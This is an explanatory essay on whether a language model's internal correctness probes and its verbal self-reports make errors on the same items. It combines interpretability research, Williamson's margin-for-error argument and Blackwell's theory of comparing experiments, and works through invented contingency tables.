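# Do language models' verbal self-reports and internal probes err on the same items?

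## What is being compared when a probe and a self-report judge the same item?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its answers to factual questions are sometimes wrong, and the wrong answers seldom look wrong, so researchers have developed ways to estimate whether an answer is right without looking it up. One way is to ask the model. Another is to run a probe, which is a small trained classifier, on the numbers the network computes while it processes the question and answer.

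An item is a single question, statement or answer that both a probe and a self-report judge, where both judgments are checked against the same ground truth. Many papers compare how many mistakes the two methods make, but few publish the item-by-item counts needed to determine whether they make them on the same items.

### Hidden states and the probe

A language model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a thousand or more numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector with information from earlier tokens. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) studies small Qwen2.5 models with 24 to 36 layers. The vector at one token after one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token that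 could come next.

A linear probe takes a hidden state *h* and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If p is above a cut-off, usually 0.5, the probe's verdict is "correct". Training sets only *w* and *b*; the language model stays as it was.

*LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own output where possible. The researchers run the question with each answer through the model and keep the hidden state at the last token. They then train one probe per layer using logistic regression, the standard method for fitting weights to yes/no labels. They pick the best layer on a development set and report results from a separate test set.

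Ghosh and colleagues trained each probe on 60% of the 500 questions they had for each combination of model and task, so each probe had far more weights than training examples. Such a probe can fit its training items almost perfectly and still be useless on others, so only mistakes on held-out items count as probe errors. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) also keeps all answers to one question in the same fold of the data, so that no probe is trained on one answer to a question and tested on another.

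It also matters what the probe learned to predict. The probes of Ghosh and colleagues predict whether ten sampled answers to a question will differ in meaning, so their errors are not errors about correctness. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a probe found more than surface features of the question. In 12 of their 24 usable combinations, at the earliest layer where the probe worked, it did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can succeed across questions by recognizing hard ones, but this doesn't help it separate a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

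A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could predict whether an answer was correct from hidden states at positions where intervening had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

### Ways of asking

A verbal self-report is what a model says when asked about its own answer, knowledge or state. The simplest form is the self-judgement, in which the model says whether its own answer is correct. Lu asks, "Do you believe the answer above is correct? Answer only with Yes or No." Lu then compares the probabilities of the two replies and keeps an item only if the probability of Yes is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7.

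Other researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100, or for a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with its own band of probability. Researchers must set a cut-off to turn either kind of answer into a verdict. For the phrases, the natural cut-off is between "Less than even" and "Better than even".

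A third approach lets the model answer or pass. Ghosh and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer, −2 for an incorrect one and 0 for a pass. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, on average, which beats passing only if p is above two thirds. A different scoring rule changes this threshold. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tried a game in which a correct answer gained one point and an incorrect one lost one point, so the threshold was one half. In his main game, the model could instead hand the question to a teammate. Ackerman designed these games to avoid relying on self-reports, and a pass is strictly an action rather than a statement. With that caveat, passes can be included in the comparison because they imply a judgment about the model's own chance of being right.

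Different forms of self-report agreed weakly or not at all in the five models Ghosh and colleagues tested. The rank correlation was 0.13 between the number and a five-label scale, 0.25 between the labels and the pass decision, and slightly negative between the number and the pass decision. The models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 numeric replies, then passed on more than a quarter of those questions when passing was an option. All five models come from a single family and have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, "the report's errors" always means errors under a particular wording and cut-off.

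### The probability of the answer is not a report

Every answer also has an output probability, the probability that the network gives to the words of that answer. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explains that this probability measures uncertainty over wordings, whereas a statement of confidence is about the claim. A claim with many good paraphrases can have a low probability in each of them, however confident the model is in the claim itself.

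Kumaran and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, six indices of output probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Ackerman gives a structural reason to expect some gap between the two. The network computes output probabilities from its final layer, so the model has no direct access to them while it generates text, though it may have access to something earlier in the network that correlates with them. Stated confidence and output probabilities may also predict different things. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), earlier work by Kumaran showed that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated output probabilities tracked correctness.

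Some measures have features of both probes and self-reports. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "True". Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, treat such measures as a hybrid between reading probabilities and asking the model. Since the prompt asks about the answer, the result is best seen as a graded self-judgement. Kadavath and colleagues also measure P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It usually comes from a classification head that they trained on top of the model, so it is closer to a probe than to a self-report.

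*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares probing with "querying", which in that paper means ranking the possible answers by output probability, not asking the model about itself.

### One question through both readouts

In an invented example, a model is asked what year the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed, and it answers 1878. This is wrong, because the bridge opened in 1878 and collapsed in December 1879.

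To get the probe's verdict, a researcher runs the question and answer through the model, takes the hidden state at the answer's last token, and computes the weighted sum. The sum is −0.8, which σ converts to 0.31. That is below 0.5, so the probe correctly classifies the answer as incorrect. The researcher then puts Lu's question to the model. The model gives Yes a probability of 0.78, so its self-report wrongly classifies the answer as correct. Lu reads the hidden state before the yes/no question appears, so the probe cannot simply pick up the model's reply.

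Now suppose the same model correctly outputs that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. The probe's score is 0.42, which counts as "incorrect", and the model again answers Yes. This time the probe is wrong, and the model's self-report would have corrected the error.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Across a whole test set, every item falls into one of four cells.

| | Report right | Report wrong |
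|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | both right | report error only |
| **Probe wrong** | exception | shared error |

A probe error is any item in the bottom row, and a report error is any item in the right-hand column. The Tay Bridge answer is a report error only. The Forth Bridge answer is an exception, meaning an item where the probe is wrong and the report is right. Containment is the share of probe errors that are also report errors. Strict nesting means containment is 100%, so there are no exceptions.

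Lu's table looks similar to this one, but it crosses whether the answer is correct with whether the model endorses it. Both mismatched cells, correct but rejected and wrong but endorsed, are report errors, and the table does not include the probe's verdict.

### Why average accuracy cannot answer the question

Suppose a probe is 90% accurate and a self-report is 75% accurate on the same 1,000 items. The probe makes 100 errors and the report makes 250, but the number of items they both get wrong can still be anything from 0 to 100.

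| Shared errors | Exceptions | Report errors only | Both right | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 150 | 750 | 100% |
| 25 | 75 | 225 | 675 | 25% |
| 0 | 100 | 250 | 650 | 0% |

The middle row shows what one would expect if the two sets of errors were independent. In every row, the report-only errors outnumber the exceptions by exactly 150. The gap in accuracy determines only this difference, not the number of exceptions, which is what the question is about.

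The probe and the self-report must share some errors if their error counts add up to more than the number of items. With 400 probe errors and 700 report errors among 1,000 items, both must be wrong on at least 100. Otherwise, average error rates don't show whether they share any errors. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) is typical of the published results. It found that the best linear probe beat the model's stated confidence on held-out test data in each of three domains, which is compatible with any row of the table. Liu and colleagues make the same point about probes and output probabilities, noting that probes are better on average but "may not be better on every example".

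Most published results use AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

The table is even harder to recover from AUROC than from accuracy, because AUROC uses no cut-off and so involves no verdicts. If a model states a confidence of 95 on every right answer and 90 on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, yet with a cut-off at 50 it endorses every mistake it makes. For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.71 for stated confidence and 0.75 for average output probability, but those two numbers don't show which answers either score gets wrong.

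### What turns on the answer

If the probe's errors are strictly nested within the self-report's, the report is wrong on every item where the probe is wrong, and on some others. Asking the model then never corrects a probe error, so when the two disagree, it is better to use the probe's answer. An argument from margins for error, the zones near a boundary where a judge cannot classify reliably, gives a theoretical reason to take this possibility seriously.

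In the first row of the table, the probe's errors are nested within the self-report's. The two readouts disagree on 150 items, and the probe is right on all of them. They agree on the other 850, but both are wrong on 100 of these. Someone with time to check only a few answers by hand should therefore check items on which the readouts agree. In the last row, all of either readout's errors are among the 350 items on which they disagree, so those are the ones to check.

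If there are exceptions, each readout could correct some of the other's errors, but only with some further sign of which readout to trust on which item. Even in the last row, deferring to the report on every disagreement would fix 100 errors and introduce 250. The number of exceptions only limits how large the gain could be.

The probe is more certain to help correct the self-report than the other way round. In this example, the probe is right on at least 150 of the report's errors, however much the two sets of errors overlap. But as Mahaut and colleagues stress, a probe needs access to the model's weights and usually labelled training data. People who use a model only through a chat window therefore have only the self-report.

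Errors that the probe and the self-report share are the worst case, because comparing the two does not reveal them. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), for example, the probe was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched the actual rate of correct answers. Yet the probe failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently, and so did a version of the model trained to state the probe's score as its own confidence. Since that version learned its confidence from the probe, it is not very surprising that both missed these errors, and the result does not show how often an ordinary self-report would miss them too.

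## Why might the probe's errors lie inside the report's errors?

One reason to expect nested errors starts from Timothy Williamson's philosophical argument, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), about how well people can know their own minds. His argument concerns one person judging one thing. Applying it to two readouts of a language model takes several extra steps, and most of the difficulty is in those steps.

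### Why knowledge needs a margin

Williamson describes a short-sighted man, Mr Magoo, looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. Magoo can't judge heights to the inch. He can know that the tree is more than 100 inches tall, but he can't know just by looking that it is more than 665 inches tall. Even if he believes this and happens to be right, he could easily have believed the same of a tree one inch shorter.

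Under a margin-for-error principle, which generalizes the point, a person knows that something is true in one case only if it is also true in every sufficiently similar case. Williamson supports such principles by appealing to safety, the requirement that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* gives the example of someone who decides out of pure pessimism that their lottery ticket has lost. They may be right, but they don't know it, because the balls could easily have bounced another way.

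### The slowly warming morning

Williamson claims that knowledge of our own feelings needs a margin for error, as knowledge of the heights of trees does. Few people would object to this for trees, but it is more surprising for feelings. Many philosophers have thought that feelings are "luminous", meaning that whenever someone has a feeling, they are in a position to know that they have it.

Against this, Williamson imagines a person who wakes up freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. She spends the whole morning concentrating on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. The change is so gradual that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, lays out the argument as four claims about these milliseconds, numbered from 0 at dawn to *n* at noon:

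- **Luminosity:** if she feels cold at moment *i*, she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold.
- **Margin:** if she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold, she still feels cold at moment *i* + 1.
- **Beginning:** she feels cold at moment 0.
- **End:** she does not feel cold at moment *n*.

These claims can't all be true. She feels cold at dawn, so by Luminosity she knows that she does, and by Margin she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps for each later millisecond implies that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts End. Beginning and End only describe the morning, so either Luminosity or Margin must be false. Williamson keeps Margin, so at some moment she feels cold without knowing it, however hard she concentrates.

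This doesn't mean that she is ever wrong about how she feels. At the last moment of feeling cold, she may well believe that she feels cold, and that belief is true but not secure enough to be knowledge.

Williamson thinks the argument works for nearly any condition that a person can leave by tiny steps, such as a pain that slowly fades. If so, people's access to their own minds differs from their access to the outside world only in degree. This makes it tempting to apply the argument to a language model that judges its own answers.

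Williamson also applies margins to knowing that one knows. Suppose Magoo's margin is 50 inches. He knows that the tree is over 600 inches only if every height within 50 inches of the true one is over 600, so the tree must be over 650. By the same reasoning, he knows that he knows this only if the tree is over 700. If the tree is 666 inches tall, he knows that it is over 600 but doesn't know that he knows. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) describes an extreme version, where a person knows something even though their own evidence makes it almost certain that they don't know it.

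### Does a feeling need a margin?

Berker accepts that safety is plausible but denies that it supports Margin. Safety rules out false beliefs in similar cases, but it allows similar cases where the claim is false and the person doesn't believe it. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. Then she has no false beliefs all morning. Williamson could close this gap by assuming that a belief held at one millisecond always survives to the next, but then at noon she would still believe that she feels cold.

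If she were judging the outdoor temperature, such perfect timing would be luck, and Berker agrees that the argument works there. With feelings it may not be luck, because for someone who has considered the matter carefully, believing that one feels cold may be part of feeling cold. Philosophers call this a constitutive connection. Berker doesn't prove that there is one, but he argues that Williamson can't assume there isn't, because defenders of luminosity typically believe in it.

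Williamson's book already contains a reply based on degrees of confidence. A millisecond after the woman last feels cold, she is almost as confident as before that she feels cold, but her confidence is now misplaced. Even if it has dropped just below the level that counts as belief, Williamson argues that her confidence a millisecond earlier was not reliable enough for knowledge.

Berker thinks this standard is too strict. If her confidence falls in step with her feeling, and her belief ends exactly when the feeling does, it's hard to see how she could be more reliable. He compares her to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No physical light changes color instantly, but people can still rely on one.

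Srinivasan defends Williamson on both points. On belief, she argues that what the woman could easily have believed matters as well as what she did believe. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. Likewise, even if the woman's belief ended at the right millisecond, it could easily have lasted a millisecond longer.

This reply fails if there is a constitutive connection, so Srinivasan also defends the stricter standard for confidence. She imagines Mirra, who sees a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. Mirra is 70% confident that the first row is real and 69% confident that the second is, and she believes something only if she is at least 70% confident of it. All her beliefs about the barns are true, yet it seems odd to say that she knows the first row is real. The example is fairly persuasive about knowledge,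 but it is less worrying for someone who only wants correct verdicts, because Mirra gets both rows right.

Other philosophers remain unconvinced. *Luminosity Everywhere*, a 2006 blog post, argues that Williamson's argument fails for every state, even the state of being such that it is raining outside. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo, 2025) allows that the argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge, but argues that it doesn't straightforwardly extend to belief.

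### From a person to a language model

Most of this dispute matters less for a model's factual answers than for feelings. Whether the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1878 doesn't depend on what any model believes. The same is true of the outdoor temperature, and Berker accepts the argument in that case. His objection becomes relevant again if researchers ask a model about its own internal states.

Srinivasan's defence also rests on the empirical claim that "creatures like us" tend to form similar beliefs in similar situations. She accepts that a creature whose confidence jumped sharply at the boundary could have luminous states. A linear probe's score can't jump in this way because it is a smooth function of the hidden state, so nearly identical hidden states get nearly identical scores. A language model's probability of answering Yes also changes continuously with its hidden states, though possibly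 very steeply. But a correct answer and an incorrect one can have very different hidden states even when they differ by only one digit, so we can't predict from smoothness alone which items will be difficult for a readout.

De Florio and Fano (2020) argue in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge* that Williamson's argument fails in science, where researchers control the uncertain zone by measuring experimental error. The objection applies to probes because researchers can measure a probe's error rate on held-out items. A probe's margin is therefore better treated as a measurable limit on its accuracy than as a limit on what it "knows". The reasoning below requires only a limit on accuracy, so it doesn't depend on Williamson being right about knowledge.

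Nobody appears to have extended the margin-for-error argument to probes and self-reports in print, so what follows is an extrapolation. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, seems to come closest. On its definition, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than one that a third party could run with the same compute or less. A probe that takes little compute and is more reliable than the self-report would seem to disqualify the self-report as introspection. However, the definition compares how reliable two processes are, not which items each gets wrong.

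### Two judges on one scale

Suppose we use a thermometer and a person's sense of temperature to judge whether it is below 10°C outdoors. The thermometer, which represents the probe, is never off by more than half a degree. The person's estimate, which represents the self-report, can be off by as much as 3 degrees.

| True temperature | Thermometer (within 0.5°) | Person (within 3°) |
|---|---|---|
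| 5° | always right | always right |
| 8° | always right | may be wrong |
| 9.8° | may be wrong | may be wrong |
| 12° | always right | may be wrong |
| 14° | always right | always right |

The thermometer can go wrong only between 9.5° and 10.5°, which is inside the 7° to 13° range where the person can go wrong.

Let *x* be an item's distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. A judge estimates *x* with an error of at most *m*, and its verdict depends on which side of the boundary the estimate falls. If |*x*| is greater than *m*, the error is too small to move the estimate across the boundary, so the judge can be wrong only where |*x*| ≤ *m*.

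If the probe has a margin *m*ₚ and the report has a larger margin *m*ᵣ, any item with |*x*| ≤ *m*ₚ also has |*x*| ≤ *m*ᵣ, so the report can be wrong on any item where the probe can be wrong.

Real judges rarely have a hard limit on their errors, so we can define a judge's unreliable zone as the items on which it would be wrong more than, say, 5% of the time. If the judge with the larger margin is more error-prone at every distance, the smaller zone still lies inside the larger one, but each judge will make a few errors outside its zone.

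### Why would the probe have the smaller margin?

Williamson's argument gives no reason to think that one judge has a smaller margin than another, so the claim that the probe's margin is smaller needs separate support. The best support is that probes are often more accurate than self-reports on average, as in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, though a better average doesn't guarantee an advantage at every distance from the boundary. A probe is also helped by training on labelled answers, whereas the model has to put its verdict into words in response to a particular prompt.

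Magoo's doubled margin suggests another reason, though the analogy is weak. If a self-report is the model's judgment about its own knowledge, it might need two margins where the probe needs one. But the probe's verdict is not the model's own knowledge, so the probe's verdict and the self-report are not steps in one chain of knowing. Also, when a model judges whether its own answer is correct, it is mainly making a judgment about the world. The analogy fits better when researchers ask a model whether it knows something.

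The report's errors might instead lie inside the probe's. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the hidden state it reads, while the model can process that state further before it answers. If that processing extracts something the probe misses, the report could have the smaller margin, at least on some kinds of question.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation works only if both readouts estimate the same quantity. Ghosh and colleagues' probes, for instance, estimate consistency rather than correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer to an item every time, the item is far from the boundary between consistent and inconsistent answers, but we can't infer from this how hard its correctness is to judge.

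Even correctness has no obvious scale like degrees for temperature. For example, 1878 is simply the wrong year for the collapse of the Tay Bridge. *x* could stand for how strongly the model's internal evidence favors the answer, but this evidence can strongly favor a wrong answer, such as a popular misconception learned in training. Both readouts may then be wrong on an item that is far from the boundary in their shared evidence, and margins don't explain such errors. The argument better fits questions with a numerical threshold, such as whether a city has more than a million inhabitants, because they have a natural distance from the boundary.

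The two readouts must also use similar boundaries. Suppose the person in the example says "below 10" only when it feels colder than 6°. At a true temperature of 10.2°, their estimate can't be lower than 7.2°, so they always correctly say it isn't below 10. The thermometer might read 9.9°, which wrongly puts the temperature below 10°. The zones are then no longer nested, even though the thermometer is far more precise. In general, the zones stay nested only if the person's cut-off is off by no more than *m*ᵣ − *m*ₚ, or 2.5 degrees here.

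This is a serious problem for actual self-reports, because models often endorse nearly everything they produce. A model that always answers Yes is right about every correct answer, so when the probe rejects a correct answer, only the probe is wrong. This happened with the Forth Bridge answer in the earlier example.

Finally, the same items must be difficult for both readouts. A thermometer in direct sunlight reads too high, while wind makes a person feel colder than the air temperature alone would. Which of them judges the temperature better may therefore depend on the weather, and no single measure of difficulty fits both. Similarly, unusual wording in the answer could disturb the probe, while the phrasing of the yes/no question could disturb the language model's self-report. Either readout could then fail on items that the other reliably gets right.

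### Nested zones do not mean nested errors

Even if all these assumptions hold, they imply only that the report is unreliable wherever the probe is. The claim that the report is wrong on every item the probe gets wrong is much stronger, because an unreliable method is still often right.

At a true temperature of 9.8°, the thermometer might read 10.1° while the person guesses 8°. The thermometer is wrong and the person is right, so this is an exception, even though the thermometer's zone lies inside the person's. Very close to the boundary, either verdict may be little better than chance, so nested zones can produce many exceptions.

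The probe's errors need not all lie inside the self-report's errors, even if the self-report uses the same information as the probe and then loses some of it, because losing information can correct a mistake by chance. Suppose a thermometer reads 10.1° when the true temperature is below 10°. A person looking through a fogged window might misread 10.1° as 9.9° and so correctly judge that the temperature is below 10°.

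The margin-for-error argument doesn't imply that the report repeats every one of the probe's mistakes. Beliefs can be unreliable without being false. In Srinivasan's example, Mirra's beliefs about the barns are all true, but on Srinivasan's account they fall short of knowledge.

A single item that the probe gets wrong and the report gets right therefore refutes strict nesting of errors, but not nesting of zones. A group of similar items on which the probe often fails and the report is almost always right would be stronger evidence against nested zones.

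## What pattern of errors does each explanation predict?

Nested margins are only one possible reason for a probe and a self-report to fail on the same items. The self-report might be an imperfect copy of the probe's verdict, or it might be biased towards Yes. The two readouts might also depend on different evidence, or both might reflect the same false belief.

The examples below calculate containment under each explanation for 1,000 invented items. Containment is hard to interpret without a baseline, which here is the report's overall error rate. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the report would be wrong on the probe's errors as often as on other items, so containment would equal that rate.

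### Nested margins

Suppose 100 items lie so close to the boundary that the probe performs at chance on them. The report performs at chance on 300 items, including those 100. Each readout is always right on all its other items. Half of the chance-level answers are wrong, so the probe makes 50 errors and the report makes 150.

If the two readouts guess independently, the report is wrong on half of the 50 items that the probe gets wrong.

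| | Report right | Report wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 825 | 125 |
| **Probe wrong** | 25 | 25 |

Containment is only 50%, even though the zones are perfectly nested. That is still far above the 15% expected by chance, so the nesting is detectable in the data.

Different numbers wouldn't raise containment, the share of the probe's errors that the report repeats, above about 50%. If a readout's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, it is wrong at most half the time, even right at the boundary. This limit applies to the report even on items the probe gets wrong, if the two estimates vary independently. Higher containment requires something more than nested margins, such as a disturbance that pushes both readouts in the same direction.

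### A degraded copy

Now suppose the report is the probe's output, reversed at random 15% of the time. A real model does not receive the probe's output, but its report may draw on the same internal information. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B evaluates its answer while writing it, stores the result at the first position after the answer, and retrieves it when someone asks for its confidence. A probe reading the hidden state at that position might detect the same evaluation.

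If the probe is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, the report repeats 85 of those errors and corrects 15 by chance. The report is also wrong on 135 of the 900 items the probe gets right, for a total of 220 errors.

| | Report right | Report wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 765 | 135 |
| **Probe wrong** | 15 | 85 |

Containment is 85%, against 22% by chance. The 15 exceptions arise by chance, like the correct reading through the fogged window.

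### Why better information does not imply nested errors

Statisticians call this kind of degradation garbling. The idea is part of a theory of how to compare sources of evidence, which Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) helped develop. In this theory, an "experiment" is any source of evidence, described by how often it gives each signal in each state of the world. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if someone who saw only A's signals could reproduce B's signal probabilities by adding randomness.

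In the example, suppose the probe is right about 90% of true items and 90% of false ones. The report can call a true item true either by keeping a right verdict or by reversing a wrong one. The probability is

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

and it is the same for calling a false item false. The report is therefore wrong 22% of the time in both classes.

Blackwell's theorem states that one experiment is a garbling of a second exactly when every decision maker, whatever the stakes, can do at least as well with the second. It is easy to see that a garbling is never more useful than the original, because anyone who has the probe's verdict can reverse it 15% of the time and then act as they would have on the report. The converse, that an experiment never more useful than another must be a garbling of it, is harder to prove.

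A report can be a garbling of the probe without repeating the probe's errors. As *On extractable shared information* (2017) points out, garbling depends only on how each source relates to the truth, not on how often the two sources agree. Any report that is wrong on 22% of true items and 22% of false ones is a garbling of this probe, even if an unrelated process produced it. Its 220 errors could include all 100 of the probe's errors or none of them.

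Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, hold the accuracy of two experts fixed and vary how the experts' signals occur together.

*Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of "better informed". One person may have more accurate information than another, or may know everything the other knows. If one experiment is a garbling of another, it is always possible, but not guaranteed, that the better-informed person has also seen the other's signal.

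A stronger condition guarantees something close to this. For one signal to be more valuable than another regardless of what else a person can consult, each possible reading of the better signal must reveal either the truth or the weaker signal's reading (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024, *Comparisons of Signals*). An experiment can be more informative in Blackwell's sense without meeting this condition (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024, *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*).

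Even the stronger condition allows exceptions. Suppose someone reads a good thermometer and a poor one, and trusts the good one whenever they conflict. This person has all of the poor thermometer's information but is still wrong when the good thermometer is wrong and the poor one is right.

The same problem affects arguments from the structure of the network. When a model must choose between YES and NO, its answer depends only on the output margin, the difference between its scores for the two words, which it computes from its final hidden state. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes these steps as a series of garblings, which can lose information but not add it, so the best possible prediction from the hidden state is at least as good as the best one from the answer. But a linear probe may fall short of the best possible prediction,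 and even a predictor that is better overall can be wrong on items that the answer gets right.

### A threshold offset

A self-report can contain useful information and still give poor verdicts because its cut-off is in the wrong place. In the extreme case, the model answers Yes to every item. Villuri and colleagues found a small model that did this on all 1,200 items of a logic test, though it was evaluating conclusions the researchers supplied rather than its own answers.

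Suppose half of the 1,000 items are true and half are false. The probe makes 50 errors in each class, and the model always answers Yes.

| Items | Both right | Report error only | Exception | Shared error | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| False | 0 | 450 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| All | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Overall containment is 50%, as it was for nested margins, but here the report is also wrong on 50% of all items, so the overlap is exactly what chance would give. The cause is visible in the breakdown by class, where the report repeats every probe error on false items and none on true items.

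The report is wrong on every false item, including the 450 that the probe gets right, so the 100% isn't evidence that the same false items are hard for both readouts. The share of the probe's errors that the report also makes would be 100% in a test of only false statements and zero in a test of only true ones.

Moving the probe's cut-off also changes containment. If a more lenient cut-off left the probe with 90 errors on false items and 10 on true ones, containment would be 90%. A stricter cut-off could reverse those numbers and give 10%, even though the report would be the same. Containment can therefore be high when both readouts lean towards Yes, even if nothing else connects their errors.

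The proportion of true to false items has a similar effect. With 800 true items and 200 false ones, a probe that is wrong on 10% of each class makes 80 errors on true items and 20 on false ones. An always-Yes report is wrong only on the false items, so it shares 20 of the probe's 100 errors, and containment is 20%.

Few reports are this extreme. If a model says Yes too readily, but not always, the difference between the classes will be smaller. Its reports will still be wrong more often on the false items the probe misclassifies than on the true items the probe misclassifies.

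Psychologists have proposed a similar explanation for results in studies of subliminal perception, where people can correctly choose between stimuli that they say they didn't see. King and Dehaene argue that the choice and the report involve different sets of responses, with different prior expectations and decision boundaries. The choice and the report can therefore differ without a special unconscious store of information.

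There is also evidence of bias in language models' verbal reports. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a circuit, a small set of connected components inside the network. Intervening on this circuit substantially improved calibration. That fits a threshold offset, but better calibration alone doesn't show that the threshold was the only problem. The circuit might also have made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

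### Separate pathways

The probe and the report might instead depend on different evidence. Suppose, as in the degraded-copy example, that the probe makes 100 errors and the report makes 220. If the errors are independent, the report is wrong on 22% of the items the probe gets wrong, the same rate as on the other items.

| | Report right | Report wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 702 | 198 |
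| **Probe wrong** | 78 | 22 |

Both readouts are exactly as accurate as in the degraded-copy example, but containment has fallen from 85% to 22%.

Separate pathways can still produce correlated errors, because some items may be hard for any method. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items are hard. The probe is wrong on 80 of these and on 20 of the easy ones, while the report is wrong on 140 hard items and 80 easy ones. If the errors are independent within each group, the two readouts would share 56 errors on the hard items and 2 on the easy ones, so containment would be 58% even though neither readout copies the other.

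The nested-margins example works the same way, with distance from the boundary as the source of difficulty. So a containment of 50% or 60% alone can't show whether the two readouts use the same internal information. To find out, researchers would need to compare items of similar difficulty.

Containment can also fall below the chance level if the probe and the report are strong on different kinds of questions. For example, the probe might make 90 errors on 500 questions about dates and 10 on 500 questions about people, while the report makes 20 and 200. If errors are independent within each group, the expected number of shared errors is about 8, compared with 22 if they were independent across all 1,000 questions. Liu and colleagues call this kind of pattern "heterogeneity". They attribute most disagreements between probes and output probabilities to different prediction pathways.

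The evidence on stated confidence is harder to interpret. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that a model's hidden states represent calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions. This doesn't make the two independent, because readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together across items. North and east are perpendicular on a map, for example, yet Italy's northern cities tend to lie further west. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* treats the finding as part of the evidence for a readout failure, in which the model has a useful internal signal but doesn't express it faithfully. That explanation is closer to a degraded copy or a threshold offset than to independence.

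### Between copying and independence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) gives a model of human confidence that shows how these cases are related. The model represents a decision and the confidence in it as two noisy internal samples of the same fact. Each sample has its own amount of noise, and a correlation, ρ, describes how much of that noise is shared. The two samples might come from parallel pathways in the brain, or one might be a noisy reading of the other.

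We can borrow this setup by letting one sample stand for the probe's score and the other for the report's. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution and each verdict depends on whether the sample is above or below zero. If we set the noise so that the probe makes 100 errors and the report makes 220, containment depends on ρ:

| Correlation of the noise | Containment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | about 55% |
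| 1 | 100% |

At a correlation of 1, the report errs on every item the probe gets wrong, and it can err on others too. The same disturbance affects both readouts but moves the report further, so any disturbance large enough to push the probe across the boundary also pushes the report across. Similarly, a cold draught might lower a thermometer's reading by half a degree and a person's estimate of the temperature by three degrees.

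This is the closest a margin-based explanation comes to predicting strict nesting. It requires both a smaller margin for the probe and a source of error shared by the probe and the self-report. Evidence that probes are more accurate supports only the smaller margin.

### A shared cause

A misconception learned in training, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, can mislead both readouts whatever their margins.

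If 100 of 1,000 items are of this kind, both readouts fail on all 100. If each readout also has an independent 1-in-30 chance of being wrong on each of the other 900, each makes 30 further errors on average, with one item in common.

| | Report right | Report wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 841 | 29 |
| **Probe wrong** | 29 | 101 |

Containment, the share of the probe's errors that the report also makes, is 78%, against 13% by chance. Because the probe and the report each make 130 errors, the share of the report's errors that the probe also makes is 78% too. For nested margins, that second share was only 17%.

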